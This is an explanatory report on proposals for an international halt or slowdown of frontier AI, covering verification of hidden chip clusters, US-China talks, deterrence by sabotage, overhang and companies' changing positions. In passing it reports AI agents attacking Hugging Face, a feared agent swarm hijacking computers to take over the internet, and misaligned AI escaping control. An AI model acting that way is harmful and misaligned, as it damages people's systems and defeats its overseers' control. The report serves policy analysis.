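Suppose a state signs MIRI's draft and conceals 5,000 H100 chips. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $156 million, which a government can easily afford. If the state set them aside before the first count, inspectors would find only a small gap in the sales records.

The building might not reveal the violation either. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips would need about 3.5 megawatts, plus power for cooling. A factory or a military base could hide that much power use.

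The cluster could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. It would need more than three years to match the largest training runs so far if its methods stayed the same. If secret researchers kept making training three times as efficient every year, the state could match those runs in about two years, spending the first on research and the second on training. Inspectors would then have about two years to find a project that trained a frontier model from scratch, but much less time if the state started with a stolen frontier model and only trained it further.

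Over two years the staff might be the biggest risk. If the project employed 200 people and each had a 1% chance per year of exposing it, the chance that somebody would do so is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

With ten people and AI systems doing the rest of the work, the chance falls to 18%. The 1% figure is invented, and the calculation treats each person's decision as independent. A state that can frighten or reward one employee can probably do the same to the others, so the real chance could be much lower.

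If chip records, spies and whistleblowers each had a 40% chance of exposing a hidden computing cluster, and those chances were independent, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. The real chance could be lower, because a skilled security service might defeat all three. Monitoring would work best if the state had to deceive people it didn't control, such as foreign chipmakers and inspectors.

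If one country suspected the other of a violation, inspectors would then have to search the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the other state can't refuse. No member has ever used this right. An AI treaty could include the same right, but governments would have to be willing to use it.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification. Inspectors have a good chance of finding a project large enough to train a frontier model from scratch, but a poor chance of finding a small one. How reliable inspectors would need to be depends on how much damage a small project could do.

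### Who gains from stopping?

Goldstein and Salib's comparison between running a race and cancelling it implies that the country behind should be more willing to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 20% chance of winning and America has an 80% chance. China should race only if winning would be more than four times as good for it as losing would be bad. America should race even if losing would be almost four times as bad for it as winning would be good. America would then be harder to persuade to stop.

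But Chinese leaders might not think they are losing. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington wanted AI talks because China was gaining an advantage. They also expected American restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

A stop would also leave China in second place. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research on better AI chips, a field in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind". Chinese officials could see such a treaty as permanent export controls that China had agreed to.

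The country that is behind could also gain a lot by cheating. If the leader stood still, seven months of secret work at the usual pace might be enough to catch up. The Soviet Union cheated on the treaty that banned biological weapons, secretly running a huge weapons programme for almost two decades after signing it in 1972. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its scientists defected in 1989.

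The United States could cheat too, and it has more chips to hide. Its top labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, so hiding 1% of it would conceal an amount equal to 16% of what Chinese labs have. China therefore has as much reason as the United States to insist on inspections.

Neither government would want to cheat if it expected to lose control of what it built. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. It also argues that the Party probably trusts itself to manage Chinese labs and worries more about an American lab rushing out a dangerous model. If so, China would have a selfish reason to want American labs to slow down, but less reason to slow down its own.

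### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials regularly call for cooperation on AI. In May 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said that the two countries should work together to improve how the world governs AI (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). In September, according to China's account of their meeting, President Xi Jinping told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). In November Xi said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

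None of these statements commits China to slowing down. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has noted that people in China use "loss of control" in many senses. American and Chinese officials could therefore both promise to prevent it but mean different things.

Shortly before the September talks, Chinese state television published a post that many observers read as China's conditions. It called on the two sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also called on America to prove that any rules would bind its own companies, and asked for independent audits of firms such as Anthropic.

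The Center for American Progress thinks America has largely met the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. The first is harder to meet, because people like Amodei defend chip controls as a way both to beat China and to make AI safer. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected.

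American officials have their own doubts. "We can't pause," Bessent said in September, because "the Chinese won't pause." America could test this prediction by making China an offer. China already has some of the means to enforce limits at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that China has the world's most extensive AI regulations, which require companies to register and test their models. It adds that these rules didn't slow innovation dramatically. The rules are therefore evidence that Beijing can supervise its labs, but not that it is willing to hold them back.

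### The talks so far

The two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because the American team consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese one included political and foreign policy officials. When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to try again, trade negotiators took over most of the coordination. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that the talks would therefore lean towards export controls and the governance of AI models.

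In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House promised the next exchange by November.

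A hotline could help if AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, since the first country's government could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer the calls. Before the November meeting, Bessent also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

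Bessent's main announcement afterwards was that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. It is unclear whether the two sides have held a formal session of the AI dialogue or whether the incident channel is working.

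Contacts between the two countries are increasing. Their officials met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, and again in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported on 3 December that Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year.

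Neither government has promised to limit development, whether by training smaller models, making fewer chips or stopping any research. The incident channel resembles the first of five steps the Center for American Progress had proposed. The second step, agreeing on which threats would require a slowdown, would matter much more. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk, but Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

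Even without a treaty, the United States could slow its AI development a little on its own. The newsletter essay *America First* raises this option, and ChinaTalk's estimates support it.

### Comparisons with arms control

Supporters of a treaty point out that hostile countries have limited dangerous technologies before. AI Frontiers cites American and Russian inspectors, who visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted nuclear warheads by hand. The START treaties also forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring.

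This shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections without trusting each other. But AI models are harder for inspectors to count than warheads, because a model is a file that its owner can easily copy. And as Aschenbrenner objected, a small violation could matter far more with AI than with nuclear weapons. Inspections can also end when relations worsen. Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

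In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect them. They left underground tests legal, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. Governments could take the same approach to AI by limiting only very large training runs. But training runs produce nothing that a distant instrument could reliably recognise, such as the shaking ground or radioactive material from a nuclear test.

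Manheim cited the ban on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly CFCs. Scientists can measure these gases in the air, and in 2018 they noticed that somebody was still releasing one of them. Researchers traced much of the gas to eastern China, and the emissions later fell. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and no government saw CFCs as a way to dominate the world. AI for specific tasks, such as finding new drugs, could provide some of what people want from superintelligence, but not the military advantage.

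### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people would rely on threats instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, propose a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, each country would hold back. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

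Deterrence doesn't require a signed agreement, so it avoids the problem of persuading China to join one. The three authors think the superpowers already deter each other, because each could disrupt the other's AI projects and would have strong reasons to. AI Frontiers treats sabotage as a fallback if a country refuses inspections or later expels the inspectors.

Deterrence depends on each country noticing its rival's progress in time. Hidden clusters are therefore a problem for deterrence as well as for a treaty, and deterrence provides no inspectors to look for them. A threat of sabotage also gives governments a reason to bury their data centres, scatter them or keep them secret, which would make a later treaty harder to check.

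The countries would also have to know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and two governments could honestly disagree about whether a new model was a bid for dominance. If the victim of sabotage thought its rival had gone too far, it might retaliate, and the conflict could spread beyond AI.

Even successful deterrence would address only part of the danger. It would discourage one country from getting far ahead, but two countries could still advance together, each tolerating the other's progress because it was keeping pace. People who mainly fear Chinese or American domination might accept that result. But deterrence would do little to address the concerns of people who expect misaligned AI to escape everyone's control, unless the governments also treated unsafe development as a reason to attack.

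## What harm could an international agreement do?

An agreement could work as its drafters intend and still leave the world worse off. Chips and training methods might improve while developers were barred from using them, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities once the restrictions ended. Research might move to places where developers are less careful, a temporary stop might become permanent, and enforcing the agreement might give governments dangerous powers. People would also go on dying of diseases that better AI might have cured.

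### Overhang

When a halt ends, developers can use everything that improved during it. According to Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire*, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Belrose thought governments would struggle to stop this growth, because consumer electronics and scientific research use the same kinds of chips.

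Training methods improve too, and probably faster. Suppose chips keep that pace and methods keep cutting the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, the estimate behind MIRI's draft. After a five-year halt, a dollar would buy 4 times as much computing power, and methods would be 243 times as efficient. Together, these gains would give developers with the same budget the equivalent of about 970 times as much computing power for training a model. An improvement that would have taken five years to arrive without a halt could then arrive in the months it takes to train a single model.

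| What the halt restricts | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Total gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 4 times | 243 times | About 970 times |
| Training runs and better chips | None | 243 times | 243 times |
| Training runs and research, which slows to a quarter of its pace | 4 times | 4 times | About 16 times |
| All of these | None | 4 times | 4 times |

Freezing chip technology shrinks the jump by a factor of four, but slowing research shrinks it by a factor of about sixty. So people who worry about overhang have a reason to support the research ban, the most controversial part of MIRI's draft. Even without a ban, the gain from better methods would probably be less than 243-fold, because researchers couldn't run the large experiments that show which ideas work.

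Governments could also end the halt gradually. If the overhang were 16-fold and they doubled the training limit every six months, developers would need two years to use it up, and safety researchers could study several generations of models during that time. Belrose thinks this would only partly help, because the computing power available for training would still grow faster than without a pause. That is true of any exit that lets developers catch up. If governments instead raised the limit at the ordinary pace, AI would stay five years behind and the treaty would never end. Belrose also expects politicians to rush or botch the exit.

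She attributes almost all the risk of a misalignment catastrophe to sudden jumps. When progress is gradual, each AI is only a little more capable than the last, so developers can use well-tested systems to help align the next one. But her argument assumes that progress will be gradual if nobody pauses, which was easier to believe in 2023. If Amodei is right that AI systems have begun to improve their successors, sudden jumps may come even without a pause, and a halt would at least give people time to prepare.

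### Work that moves elsewhere

Belrose assumed that only some countries would pause. The others would then invest heavily in AI, hoping to leap ahead, and would attract the least careful researchers. As they caught up, the countries that had paused would come under pressure to resume.

A treaty that included the United States and China would prevent much of this displacement, because the remaining countries would have few advanced chips and would struggle to buy more. Displacement is therefore a stronger objection to a Western pause than to a treaty that controls chip sales.

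The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause with an exemption for national security could move a country's AI development from its companies to its armed forces. The public would then know less about it, developers might do worse alignment work, and leaders could use the AI to seize power. A treaty could cover military projects too, but governments are especially reluctant to let foreign inspectors into military sites.

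Belrose also expects a pause to damage safety research. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to study, and she thinks their theories did little good and some harm. A halt now wouldn't recreate those conditions, because researchers would keep today's models, which are far more capable than GPT-4. In 2023, the few alignment researchers Astral Codex Ten had consulted still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. But findings from today's models may not apply to superintelligence, and a longer halt would make this problem worse.

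### Temporary bans that last

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) notes that some past moratoriums ended quickly, such as the one scientists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms. Others became lasting bans, such as those on human cloning. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end.

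He expects governments to keep extending a halt because nobody can prove that a new AI is safe, and he doubts that companies could meet a strict standard of proof within decades. Meanwhile, the overhang would grow, giving officials another reason to fear ending the halt.

Bostrom compares people deciding when to launch superintelligence to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whenever the launch date arrives, they may decide to wait a little longer. Competition usually prevents such delays because somebody else goes first, but a treaty that binds everyone removes that pressure.

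Manheim didn't believe that a rule would stay in place once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. That doesn't fully answer Barnett, because people may never agree. A better reply is that many lasting bans, such as the one on cloning, cover things that few people want to buy, whereas companies, armies and patients would all want AI. Such demand makes a permanent ban less likely but doesn't rule it out. Germany closed its nuclear plants even though people wanted the electricity, and Alexander points out that California has effectively banned building houses even though people need them.

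Barnett answered that California can ban housing even if other places keep building, but an AI ban fails if even one country trains advanced AI, so a permanent halt would be harder to sustain. He worries that a long halt would either collapse, releasing the overhang, or survive only because governments became much more intrusive.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Barnett cites an estimate that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount of compute that cost roughly $1 million in 2023. MIRI's draft would ban only training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the estimate is right, someone could one day build human-level AI within the draft's limit.

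The largest training runs so far have used about 500 times the draft's limit. If methods improve threefold every year, a run at the limit could match them after about six years, and a group with 16 undeclared chips could complete such a run in another two years. If a research ban slowed progress to a quarter of its pace, matching them would take about 23 years. So inspectors in data centres and labs might be enough for a short halt, but for a halt lasting decades, governments would have to search for much smaller groups of chips.

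They would also have to watch researchers, which Barnett thinks would mean policing what people ordinarily consider free speech. He tentatively concludes that only a global police state could sustain a halt for more than a few decades. He also fears that the distrust and corruption created by such a state would outlast the halt, much as decades of communist rule still affect politics in eastern Germany.

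Alexander calls the fear of a world dictatorship silly. He argues that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because the treaties don't work, and that voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban that interfered with their laptops. One commenter on Barnett's post expected states to abandon a halt before accepting totalitarian rule. But voters have little influence in autocracies such as China, whose government already watches its citizens closely. If Alexander is right, a halt would probably end before it became tyrannical, so it might not last the decades that some supporters want.

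In the 2023 debate, according to Astral Codex Ten, Quintin Pope thought the greatest danger from AI was that it would concentrate power in dictators or corporations. He thought this because AI systems could be more loyal than human subordinates and would let people turn money and political power into intelligence more efficiently. He opposed rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few large, supposedly safer companies, and preferred rules that helped small labs catch up.

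Pope's argument is more effective against licensing than against a halt that binds everyone. If governments had to stop too, no dictator could use more powerful AI. But exemptions for armies or favoured companies would concentrate power in the way he feared. Ending a halt could also concentrate power if America and China, which would run the agreement under MIRI's draft, let themselves build superintelligence first.

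### What waiting would cost

In 2023 Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. He thought that without AI, the chance of people being dead or civilization being in serious decline within a century was more than 50%. He considered engineered diseases the most likely cause, followed by economic stagnation, authoritarian government and falling birth rates. He still supported short, carefully designed pauses.

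Alexander's numbers can be used to estimate how long a halt could be worthwhile. Suppose the other dangers add up to exactly 50% over a century, are equally likely every year, and would end if AI went well. Suppose too that decline is as bad as destruction. A five-year halt would then add a 3.4% risk, so to be worthwhile it would need to reduce the risk from AI from 20% to about 17%. A halt of more than 32 years wouldn't be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe. These assumptions probably make short halts look worse than they are, because Alexander expected the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, and most people would prefer decline to extinction.

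Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also compares the risk of launching AI with the dangers that build up during a delay. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

Bostrom develops this idea by considering only people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if it succeeded. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people more years on average than never launching it when

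(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

But developers could also wait until AI was safer. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the best wait in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching now, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are people's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help. The formula gives these waits:

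| Risk of launching now | If safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent could therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning and still want to wait nine years. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a variant that accounts for risk aversion, which shortens the wait to 7.4 years. The result depends heavily on how quickly safety research would progress during a halt, which Belrose and supporters of a halt disagree about.

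Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a highly capable system and can study it. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards advanced AI, then possibly pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) discussed the paper in *Import AI 445* and wrote that a late pause might make sense but would be risky. People who expect a superintelligence to escape before anyone can study it safely would think Bostrom's pause came too late.

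Leaving out future generations changes the answer greatly. In 2003 Bostrom argued that, if future people count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. Critics of the new paper objected that, by its reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of living forever. Bostrom replied that he was studying one part of a more complicated moral view, not claiming that only living people matter. One commenter defended the narrower view by arguing that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants.

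The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that Bostrom had also ignored what living people want. He thought most of them would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a serious problem for using Bostrom's calculations as policy, since a patient can refuse surgery even when it would improve their odds.

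### How would a halt end?

Governments can't decide when to end a halt until they agree on what it is for. One government might want to prevent AI from escaping human control, while another might worry more about engineered diseases, war or unemployment. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed past treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty because it had succeeded. They mainly explained how a country could leave.

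He considers an agreement that limits the computing power used for training and raises the limit in steps as its conditions are met. A good condition should reflect the real level of risk, be easy to check and leave countries enough control over their own decisions. He also prefers conditions that have worked in earlier treaties, but gives this the least weight. He rates seven possibilities as follows.

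| What would loosen or end the limits | Reflects the real risk | Easy to check | Preserves countries' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| A member leaves because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low |
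| Enough progress on safety and preparing society | High | Medium | Medium |
| A new organisation proposes conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High |

A fixed end date for a halt is easy to check, but companies could spend the halt preparing to race as soon as it ended. If the end depended on the number of incidents instead, someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents deliberately, and a lack of incidents with today's AI wouldn't show that more powerful AI was safe.

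Progress on safety is the condition for relaxing a treaty's limits that best reflects the actual danger, but somebody has to define that progress. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total, trying to make it produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had depended on the first test, governments could have relaxed its limits too soon.

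Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society, and the members would have to approve them. If the members couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

MIRI's draft has no end date, so its limits stay until members agree to relax them. The limits in Finke's plan expire unless members agree to extend them. A single major power could therefore prolong MIRI's halt or end Finke's by refusing to agree. This gives people who fear a permanent ban reason to prefer an expiry date, and people who fear misaligned AI reason to prefer limits that continue by default, because alignment may not be solved in five years.

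Countries could also leave early. Finke would let a member withdraw because of extraordinary events after four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. He wants members to have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts catching up. These terms are looser than those in MIRI's draft, so they might persuade more countries to join, but a member could keep its chips and leave when it thought it could win the race. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

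## How have the AI companies' stated positions changed?

A treaty on AI would mainly restrict a handful of companies. One of them, OpenAI, proposed an international agency for superintelligence in 2023, when few governments had thought about the subject. The companies' leaders have changed their positions more than once since then. A company gives up little by talking about slowing down, more by making a promise it can't easily withdraw, and still more by actually delaying.

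### OpenAI's early promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race that left no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical condition for doing so might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

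This would end a race without government involvement, because the company that is behind would join the one that is ahead. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to conclude that its rival doesn't qualify. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing, although leaders of both companies thought very powerful AI was close.

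In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a role for governments. They thought the world would eventually need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would have authority over every project above some threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies used their models. They also suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI improved each year, which is close to what Dario Amodei would call pacing three years later. Later that month, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

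OpenAI's leaders did not want to stop building AI. They thought a stop would require something like global surveillance and might fail even then. They said only that the agency would be needed "eventually", so OpenAI could support it and keep building.

### Competition with China

In July 2024 Altman wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian governments. He still mentioned an agency like the IAEA, but only as one option. In 2023 he had recommended to the Senate that the government license powerful models, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership.

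Anthropic also talked more about winning. In March 2025 it told the US government to "take decisive action to maintain technological leadership", according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. Unlike Microsoft and Nvidia, it wanted stricter export controls on chips. Clark (2025) warned a House committee that without strong controls, the data centres for frontier training could move abroad, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies already had the advantage and mostly needed not to squander it.

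None of this ruled out an agreement, and Amodei wanted a lead partly so that America could be careful without falling behind. But the policies Anthropic asked for in those years placed little burden on Anthropic itself. Export controls restrict its Chinese competitors. In the United States, it supported laws that made companies publish their safety procedures, which it was already doing.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

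In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. Karnofsky hoped governments would turn company policies of this kind into law. Anthropic dropped the promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It now publishes a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on risk.

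Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. Amodei later criticized fixed rules, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that when a company gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little can take up 95% of its effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list.

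Kaplan's reason applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors. People had valued the promise because Anthropic was supposed to keep it even when that was expensive. His argument is also an objection only to pausing unilaterally. Amodei's reason supports updating the list of safeguards, but a company can do that and still promise to pause when its safeguards fall short.

Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time he found the change understandable but worrying. He thought it showed that methods for measuring and reducing the risks weren't keeping up with the models. He also feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow slowly without setting off an alarm. Anthropic's new condition makes this more likely, because no company has a significant lead in a close race, which is when developers have the least time to be careful.

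The change was consistent with what Amodei had written a month earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*. There he criticised "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that disaster was inevitable and quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He also criticised people who demanded extreme actions without enough evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this a false and unhelpful account of people more worried than Amodei, and concluded that Amodei was affirming his commitment to racing.

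### Amodei's June essay

By June 2026 Amodei thought publishing safety procedures was no longer enough. He said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so early laws might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview then showed that frontier AI could seriously threaten computer security, and he expected biological risks to follow soon.

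Amodei wanted the United States to regulate AI roughly as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the first three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He did not propose any limit on training. He thought AI might come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps soon, and that it would then need stricter rules, but he didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves".

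Internationally, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would also adopt compatible safety rules and defend each other. They would gradually admit other countries that met their standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. The main purpose was to keep democracies ahead. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

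The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that some risks, such as a biological weapon designed with AI, would threaten people whether or not their governments belonged to the coalition, and that a closed group would struggle to check what outsiders were doing. Like Amodei's coalition, MIRI's draft treaty uses access to chips to attract members, but it puts China at the centre of the agreement from the beginning, while Amodei's coalition would initially exclude China.

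In the same month, Anthropic announced that it would work with governments, researchers and rival companies over the coming months to find out whether a coordinated slowdown was feasible. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the announcement was more marketing than a concrete plan, and that a country could hide a training run much more easily than a missile silo.

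### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September Amodei called for slower progress. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He wrote that studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he described current models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

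Amodei is probably right that nobody could have learned about swarms of AI agents from GPT-4. But the people who called for a pause in 2023 also wanted time to write safety rules that outside auditors would enforce. In 2026 he was still asking Congress to require outside testing, so the extra time would have been useful for at least that purpose.

He had changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, since similar but less serious incidents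 had occurred, including at Anthropic.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments didn't have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts, such as METR's, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it follows its own safety rules, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models, including during training.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult.
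3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas an evaluator invited in by a company can only report what it finds.

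### How far would Amodei go with China?

According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can safely slow down only by the length of their lead. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects would overtake them and take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid.

Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. But with a lead of around seven months over China, America can't gain that much time by itself without falling behind. It would have to increase its lead first or persuade China to slow down too, and Amodei wants to try both. He supports stricter chip controls, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation.

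Amodei described four levels of ambition for an agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that they start with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and end with a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles.

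The newspaper's commentator answers that nobody can monitor AI self-improvement from outside the way satellites could count missiles. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. This is a good objection to checking a speed limit on AI development by satellite. It is weaker if inspectors can work inside the labs, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. But letting American and Chinese inspectors into each other's labs would be a much bigger step than letting METR into Anthropic.

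The commentator also thinks chip controls are the wrong way to get China to cooperate, and cites a model by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two players. In the model, which has four possible outcomes, the players' choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists.

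| Outcome | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it |

Amodei fears Subversion, and wants to use chip controls to stop China from taking advantage of an American slowdown. But in the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, America should do more to share evidence of danger with China. The commentator says Amodei gave this one sentence. Even if chip controls don't change what China wants, they could still limit how fast it sprints.

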